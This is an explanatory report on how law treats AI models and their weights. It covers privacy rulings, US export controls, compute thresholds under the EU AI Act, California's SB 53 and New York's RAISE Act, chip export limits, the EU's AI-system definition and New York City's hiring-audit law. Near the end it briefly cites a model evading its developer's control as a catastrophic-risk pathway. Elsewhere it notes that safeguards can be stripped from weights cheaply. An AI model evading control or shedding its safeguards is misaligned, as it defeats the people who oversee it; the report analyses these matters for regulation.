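In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient could do so. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026.

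Regulators can also act against a service without changing its model. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and allowed it back after OpenAI told users more about how it handled their data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that these remedies did not change the underlying model, which may still have contained personal data.

### Clearview's algorithm and its database

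Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and built a face search engine for the police. It works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a face encoding.
2. Clearview stores the encoding with the photograph and a link to its source.
3. A police officer uploads a photograph of a suspect, and the network encodes that too.
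4. The software finds the closest stored encodings and shows the officer the matching photographs.

Real encodings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the suspect's encoding is (0.3, 0.8), a stored encoding of (0.2, 0.9) is 0.14 away and probably belongs to the same person. A stored encoding of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.92 away and probably belongs to somebody else.

When regulators accused Clearview of violating people's privacy, it replied that the algorithm and the database are separate, and that the algorithm is neutral. This is technically correct, since the network could still encode new faces if the company deleted the database. In 2022 Clearview settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing not to sell most private companies access to the database, and said it would offer them the algorithm alone.

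But the point does not help much with the search engine, which needs both parts. The encodings are themselves personal data, since they exist to identify people and Clearview stores each one with a photograph. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered the company to destroy the images and encodings it had collected from people in Australia. Clearview has kept operating in most of the United States but has not been able to in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

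Even when the parts are treated separately, a regulator may still order the algorithm deleted. Also in 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs. The order used a process trigger, since it applied whether or not anyone could recover a face from the models.

### The American export rule

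In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first US export control aimed specifically at model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

Officials chose to control the weights because a model produces meaningless output without them. Weights are also easy to copy, and someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model over the internet, because the developer kept the weights. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. Licence applications for most other destinations faced a presumption of refusal.

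The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models no more capable than the best published one. The first exception meant that a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide. The Bureau explained that open models were then less powerful than the best closed ones, that it knew of none above 10²⁶ operations, and that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The second exception would have raised the threshold automatically as open models improved, whereas officials in the 1990s had to go back to Congress to raise the limits on computers.

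The Bureau described AI models as "software programs" but listed weights under "technology", a part of the control list that usually covers know-how such as blueprints. The inconsistency was harmless because the new entry named the weights directly, so nobody had to decide whether they were software.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not formally withdrawn it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that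 the entry for model weights was removed.

In late 2026 the United States therefore had no specific licence requirement for exporting weights, although general rules on prohibited users and uses could still apply. Officials concentrated on chips instead. The November rule restricts chip exports to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A January 2026 policy on chip sales to China and Macau covers weights indirectly. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must verify that a cloud provider receiving the chips will not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

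### One file in four categories

A single file can belong to several of these categories at once. For example, a closed language model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train might output a private person's phone number in response to one simple prompt and the lyrics of a song in response to another.

| Law | Question | Answer for this model |
|---|---|---|
| UK patent law | Does the network tell a computer how to manipulate data? | Yes, it is a program |
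| EU privacy law | Is anyone reasonably likely to obtain a person's data from it? | Yes, it contains personal data |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Is it closed, above the compute threshold and better than any open model? | If so, exporting it needed a licence |
| Copyright law | Can people get the lyrics out? | Yes, so it is a copy on the Munich court's reasoning |

These answers can change independently. If the developer made the model forget the phone number, the model could stop being personal data but would still be a program. Publishing the weights would have taken them outside the export rule, but it would make the privacy problem worse. A lawyer who argued that the model cannot contain personal data because the Supreme Court calls it a program would repeat the mistake in the piano-roll case, where Justice Day wrote as if part of a machine could not also be a record.

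### Testing a definition

A law that regulates weights has to define them. Sun and colleagues found 43 definitions of an AI model and similar terms, and traced most official ones to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD defined a model as a representation of the world outside an AI system, but by 2024 it defined a model as the part of the system that turns inputs into outputs. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters (weights and other learned values) together with their architecture, the specification needed to run them.

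The January 2025 export rule instead controlled only the parameters, which it defined as "any value learned during training". Four variations on one model show how much this choice matters. Suppose the original is a closed model covered by the rule, with 100 billion 16-bit weights that take up 200 gigabytes.

- **Compressed copy:** An engineer rounds each weight to 4 bits, so that 0.647 might become 0.6. The file shrinks to 50 gigabytes and the model usually works almost as well.
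- **Add-on:** Engineers can modify a model by training a small extra file, called an adapter. For a layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the adapter might need only 8,000 numbers instead of a million. It does nothing without the original model.
- **Smaller model trained on outputs:** A developer trains a model with 5 billion weights to imitate the original's answers, a method called distillation. This takes 10²³ operations.
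- **Split weights:** A company stores a quarter of the weights on each of four servers in different countries.

| Variation | January 2025 export rule | Sun and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Probably covered, though the rounded values are not exactly what training produced | Probably a model |
| Add-on | Unclear, because the rule did not say whether the original's training counts towards the add-on | Not a model on its own |
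| Smaller model | Not covered | A separate model |
| Split weights | Each quarter covered | No quarter is a model, but all four together are |

The export rule partly addressed compression. A note on foreign-made weights treated rounding as a form of further training, so a company could not avoid control by rounding the weights. The rule did not cover the smaller model, because that model's own training was far below the threshold and the work of collecting training data did not count. Yet the smaller model might do many of the same things as the original. Read literally, the rule would also have required a licence to export just one of the original's weights, which is useless by itself.

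Suppose lawmakers want to stop particular powerful models from reaching certain buyers. The following wording would handle all four cases:

> "Controlled weights" means numerical values, in any format, that (a) come from the weights of a listed model, from further training of that model, or from training another model mainly on its outputs; and (b) together with anything else the recipient has or can readily obtain, allow the recipient to run a model that scores at least 90 per cent as well as the listed model on the regulator's tests.

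A compressed copy that scores 98 per cent is covered. The add-on is covered if the buyer has the original or can easily get it. A quarter of the weights is covered if the buyer can get the other three quarters. A smaller model is covered if it scores 95 per cent but not if it scores 60 per cent.

The test score is the weak point. An exporter could apply the 2025 threshold from its training records, but under this wording it would have to test each version and find out what the buyer already has. The score can also miss the most important abilities. A smaller model might get only 60 per cent overall and still be as good as the original at finding security flaws, which may be what worried the lawmakers.

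## 2023–2026: Training compute as a legal threshold

The export rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations had already appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. A developer that trained a model with more computation than this had to tell the government about the training and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) credits the order with showing that officials can run such a reporting scheme, although nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to mislead officials.

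Other rules also use training compute to decide which models they cover. The table shows their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Licence to export unpublished weights | Never enforced, withdrawn November 2026 |
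| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10²³ | Model is probably "general-purpose" | In use |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk" | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, normally the company that developed it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to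 train.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use these powers when those fail.

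California and New York place extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's original bill instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for their most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change the threshold, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. Revenue is easier to check than spending on computation, but a company with little revenue can still train a powerful model.

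Congress had not passed a law on such models by March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### Six operations per weight per token

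Written as a formula, the engineers' estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

To produce an output, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Adjusting the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Two calculate how much the weight contributed to the error, and two pass the error back to the previous layer. The taxi-fare model did not need the last two because it had only one layer.

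Here is the estimate for a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and for one with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

These are roughly the figures for two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the smaller of which reproduced the first Harry Potter novel. EU rules classify both as general-purpose models, but only the larger is above the systemic-risk threshold. Neither reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in California and New York.

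A smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one. One example model in the Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another has 600 million weights but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ operations and puts it above the general-purpose threshold.

The formula can also give a badly wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning it uses only some of its weights for each token. It has 671 billion weights, uses about 37 billion at a time, and had 14.8 trillion training tokens:

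Counting every weight: 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵

Counting only the weights in use: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Only the second figure approximates the number of operations the computers performed, and it is well below the EU threshold. An official who used the first figure would misclassify the model because they misunderstood its mechanism. The Commission avoids this by recommending the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token.

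Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, running at about half of it:

200,000 × 3,600 × (300 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³

The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, whereas the 1990s formula for computers gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

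### What counts as training?

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, recommend counting everything that directly contributes to adjusting the weights, with specific exceptions. The Commission's list is broader in some respects:

| Counted | Not counted |
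|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's own later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private training data with a model, including samples the developer throws away | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training another model whose outputs the new one imitates |
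| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

The exception for imitation, or distillation, can make a large difference. Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-weight model to write a trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 8 billion weights. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, because nothing is being adjusted:

Generating the data: 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 8.1 × 10²³

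Training the small model: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²²

The total is about 8.6 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Including the large model's own training would raise it to about 3.9 × 10²⁵, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the developer had instead found the same data on a public website, only 4.8 × 10²² would count, and the small model would fall below the general-purpose threshold too.

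The exception is justified because, without it, almost any small model that learned from a very large one would count as a systemic risk, however weak it was. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models only if they cost more than $5 million in computation. The final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

### What the count misses

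Erben and colleagues think that training compute is still the best available guide to a model's abilities before release, but that the connection between the two has weakened. DeepSeek's models help show why, because the company published details of its training methods that most of its competitors kept secret. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, but developers can still use the same techniques.

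Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computation. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as many operations to train as Meta's 405-billion-weight model, yet it did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own report. Part of the improvement came from training on answers written by another DeepSeek model rather than from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, over a longer period, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

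Later training can also improve a model substantially with little computation. DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 further to produce R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems and R1 solved 80 per cent. The EU counts the extra training, but an increase of about 5 per cent rarely moves a model across a threshold.

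DeepSeek then fine-tuned a model with only 7 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The small model solved 56 per cent of the same problems, more than V3 had. A mathematics competition is a narrow test, and the small model knows much less than V3 about most other subjects, but a regulator may be worried only about a narrow ability.

A model can also do better if it spends more computation on each answer. When DeepSeek took a single answer from R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, it was right 71 per cent of the time. When the company generated 64 answers and took the most common one, the score rose to 87 per cent. The gain can be larger if the user can check the answers, for example by running a piece of code. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

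1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

A model's weights and training compute stay the same whether it attempts a problem once or fifty times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none attaches any duty to the computation a model uses when it answers. It suggests that extra computation at this stage could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and how much training compute the extra computation can replace depends heavily on the task.

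ESM3, a specialised model that generates proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That is above the revoked US order's threshold for biology but below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, since the Act allows this for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. However, the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, and its guidelines define such models mainly by their ability to generate language, images or video.

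### The one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune models that somebody else developed. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the 405-billion-weight model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A bank that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents would use far less:

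6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰

The bank could do this 50,000 times before it crossed the line. The Commission accepts that few modifications cross it now, and says it wrote the rule mainly for the future. A company that does cross the line has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

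The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would have made companies that modify large models into providers more easily. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute must instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model. Oddly, someone modifying the 405-billion-weight model without this information would become a provider after about a quarter as much computation as someone who had it.

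Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule does not apply to the original developer. Whatever that developer does after the main training run belongs to the same model's life cycle, so the EU would treat R1 as a later stage of V3. If an outside company had produced R1 from V3, it would probably not have become a provider, because it would have used far less than a third of the original computation, even though the model's score on the mathematics test doubled. The rule sensibly spares companies that make minor changes, but computation is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, can take very little computation.

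### The case for a crude number

A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The EU can therefore require notification before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute as the first trigger because tests cannot anticipate every danger. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies and universities.

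Large training runs are in principle hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari's paper on hardware cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' self-reported figures.

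Both supporters and critics of compute thresholds often describe them as a first filter, to be followed by a closer look at the model. The EU has a procedure for making exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can present evidence, such as test scores, that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its abilities, number of users and access to tools.

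These procedures address much of the criticism, if officials use them. California's law gives officials no equivalent power to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, so models below that threshold remain outside the law. The gaps left by distillation and better algorithms are therefore more serious in California than in the EU.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They then forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

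| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, middle forecast | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecasts extend trends from 2017 to 2023, and not every model will be sold in the EU, but there is little doubt about the direction. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months.

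Whether this is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. The computation used for leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, while better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for any given ability. If growth of 4.5 times a year and a halving every eight months both continued for three years, two lawmakers who had started with 10²⁵ would want very different numbers:

To keep covering only the largest models: 10²⁵ × 4.5³ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶

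To keep covering models of the same ability: 10²⁵ ÷ 2⁴·⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

The AI Act's definition supports the higher number because it refers to the "most advanced models", which the Commission has said is not a fixed level of ability. Erben and colleagues also want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and according to Ansari they recommend raising it to 10²⁶. But a model that can help somebody build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. A lawmaker worried about that risk would have to lower the threshold or rely on direct tests of the ability.

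Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their middle forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the number that Erben and colleagues have in mind. But a developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much computation its competitors had used, which they often keep secret.

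Another proposal is to adjust for better algorithms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a measure called "effective compute". If a developer's methods are ten times as efficient as a reference method, 10²⁴ operations would count as 10²⁵. This is closer to what the regulator cares about, but someone would have to measure how efficient each developer's methods are, which removes much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

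The Commission can change the EU threshold through a *delegated act*, without a new law. Its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technological developments make this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The changes to the Act that took effect in July, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), did not alter the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in September.

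The Commission has been quicker to revise its own guidelines. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that it raised the general-purpose threshold from 10²² in the draft to 10²³ in the final version, after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples were academic projects the law was not meant to cover. In California, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

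### Chips that fit under the limit

The United States has also set numerical limits on the chips used for training. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange matters because large models are trained on many chips at once.

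Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a connection speed of 400. It modified its faster H100 chip in a similar way to make the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software that reduced the time the chips spent waiting for data from each other.

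In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. It also added lower limits that took account of a chip's size, so that a buyer could not simply combine many small, efficient chips. Nvidia responded with the H20. A chip like this needed a licence if its score reached 2,400, or if its score divided by its area in square millimetres reached 3.2. The H20 stayed just below both:

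Score: 148 × 16 = 2,368

Score per square millimetre: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The limits left out memory speed, which became more important. Nobody misunderstood these chips, and Nvidia was following the rules as written. At peak speed it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100, so the H20 is a poor chip for training. But it can read its memory faster than the H100. A chip generating text has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and often spends more time on this than on arithmetic. The H20 was therefore well suited to running reasoning models like R1, which produce long answers.

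In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, and it started granting licences that August. The January 2026 policy on sales to China allowed case-by-case approval of much faster chips. It caps the score at 21,000 and memory speed, which the 2022 and 2023 rules did not limit, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800, is below both limits.

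## 2023–2026: Defining AI systems and dangerous capabilities

Regulators can apply numerical limits on computation without deciding what counts as AI or what a particular model can do. Those questions are harder, and other rules depend on the answers. Most of the EU AI Act applies only to "AI systems", a New York City law covers hiring tools that use machine learning, and AI companies have promised extra precautions for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities.

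### What the EU calls an AI system

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) divide the AI Act's definition into seven elements. The table shows how these elements apply to a linear regression in a spreadsheet, a junk-mail filter that follows rules written by a programmer, and a chatbot based on a language model.

| Element | Regression | Fixed-rule filter | Chatbot |
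|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts after release (optional) | No | No | Usually not |
| Has a stated or implied objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to produce its outputs | Only narrowly | No | Yes |
| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Predictions | Decisions | Content |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

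Most of these elements exclude few programs. A program has enough autonomy if it turns typed inputs into an output by itself, and it does not have to adapt after release. Whether a program counts as an AI system therefore depends mainly on whether it "infers". According to the Act's preamble, the techniques that make inference possible are machine learning and methods that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge.

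If an analyst fits the taxi-fare model's two weights to a thousand past rides, the model becomes a linear regression. It is probably not an AI system under the guidelines, although it has learned from data and so, on a plain reading, infers. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". They also exclude very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

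Read broadly, the guidelines' exclusion of regression goes too far. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, such as the chance that an email is junk or that a borrower will default. One of the guidelines' own examples of an AI system is a junk-mail filter trained on labelled emails, which a programmer could build with logistic regression. Banks have long used it for credit scores, and the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. A narrower reading, which excludes regression only when it helps with some other calculation, avoids the contradiction. Most examples in that part of the guidelines fit this reading, such as a weather simulation that uses machine learning to approximate how clouds behave.

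The definition excludes an email filter that junks every message that comes from an unknown sender and contains the word "lottery", because a person wrote the filter's only rule. The guidelines include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which also apply knowledge that people wrote down but combine it to reach a conclusion. The guidelines do not explain how much combining is enough. They also list search methods among the techniques of AI, yet exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position with a formula. This roughly describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

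The chatbot clearly meets the definition because its language model learned from data and produces content. A helpdesk bot that offers a menu of prepared answers would fall outside the definition, even if customers could not tell the two apart.

Whether a system meets the definition depends partly on how it was made. If a machine-learning program studies 10,000 emails and arrives at the same "lottery" rule that the programmer wrote, the two filters treat every message identically, but only the learned one could be an AI system. One reason for the distinction is that a rule nobody chose is more likely to contain an unnoticed bias. The guidelines also suggest that many years of established use may show that a system does only "basic data processing". This is harder to defend, because language models will also have been in use for many years by 2040.

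The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the Act differently.

### Which systems are high-risk?

The Act imposes no duties on most AI systems. Compliance is costly for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing. Companies usually have to decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk.

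In early 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 systems. Its *AI Act* (2023) reported that 18 per cent were high-risk, 42 per cent low-risk and 40 per cent unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been from 18 to 58 per cent. The same year, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that only the computer scientists on its team could identify some high-risk cases, while other cases needed the lawyer.

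*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used the final text of the Act to classify 628 German AI startups. Researchers worked from the startups' websites and product descriptions, using a language model followed by legal review. They could classify 559 startups, of which 142 (25.4 per cent) had at least one high-risk product or use. The institute concluded that the Commission's 2021 forecast of a 5 to 15 per cent high-risk share does not apply to German startups.

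But the Commission's forecast was about applications, and the study counted companies. The startups had 2,451 uses between them, or about four each, and the researchers gave each company the classification of its riskiest use. If 7 per cent of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, the share of companies with at least one would be:

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%

High-risk uses are probably concentrated in certain companies, such as makers of medical software, so the share of uses that are high-risk is likely to be above 7 per cent. The Commission's forecast could still be right.

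Researchers did the classifying in these studies, but in *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a large company as they used an online questionnaire based on the Act. The researchers watched the first 11 classify systems from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone. The employees had trouble with the legal definitions and with working out whether the Act applied, and clear explanations and examples helped. The study looked mainly at what people found difficult, not at how often they were right. A direct test of consistency would compare many companies' answers for the same ten systems.

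The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, with examples from various sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Companies also have more time to prepare under a deal EU negotiators reached the same month, with the high-risk duties starting in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products.

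### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The law covers tools based on machine learning or similar methods that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer:

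- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

These conditions depend on how the employer makes decisions, so the same software can be covered at one company and not at another. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 30 per cent, and the interview and work experience 35 per cent each. Two candidates get the following marks:

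| | Tool's score (30%) | Interview (35%) | Experience (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76.0 |
| Candidate B | 50 | 72 | 72 | 65.4 |

Candidate A gets the job even though candidate B did better on everything except the tool's score. That score determined the outcome, but the law does not cover the tool because the employer gave its score the smallest weight. A criterion's weight is a poor measure of its influence when candidates differ much more on that criterion than on the others.

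In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The study does not conclude that the rest broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that their tool was outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which the study calls "null compliance".

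Employers also have reasons to stay outside the scope of the city's law. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.75, and under federal practice a ratio below 0.8 can prompt a discrimination investigation. The city's law does not forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could lead to a lawsuit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

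In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department accepted most of the recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

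The state's findings show that officials did a poor job of checking employers that accepted that the law applied to them. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the findings do not cover employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. More inspectors could catch badly done audits, but the law would still not cover an employer that gives its tool slightly less weight than the interview. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills that would close this gap.

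### Three definitions of a dangerous capability

The most demanding AI rules concern what a model could do if it were misused or left unsupervised. The EU, California and the AI company Anthropic have each defined these dangerous capabilities differently.

The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so a model's capabilities can stop qualifying when competing models improve.

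California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" by its consequences, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

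Anthropic's 2025 safety policy specified the model's users in one of its thresholds, which was the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

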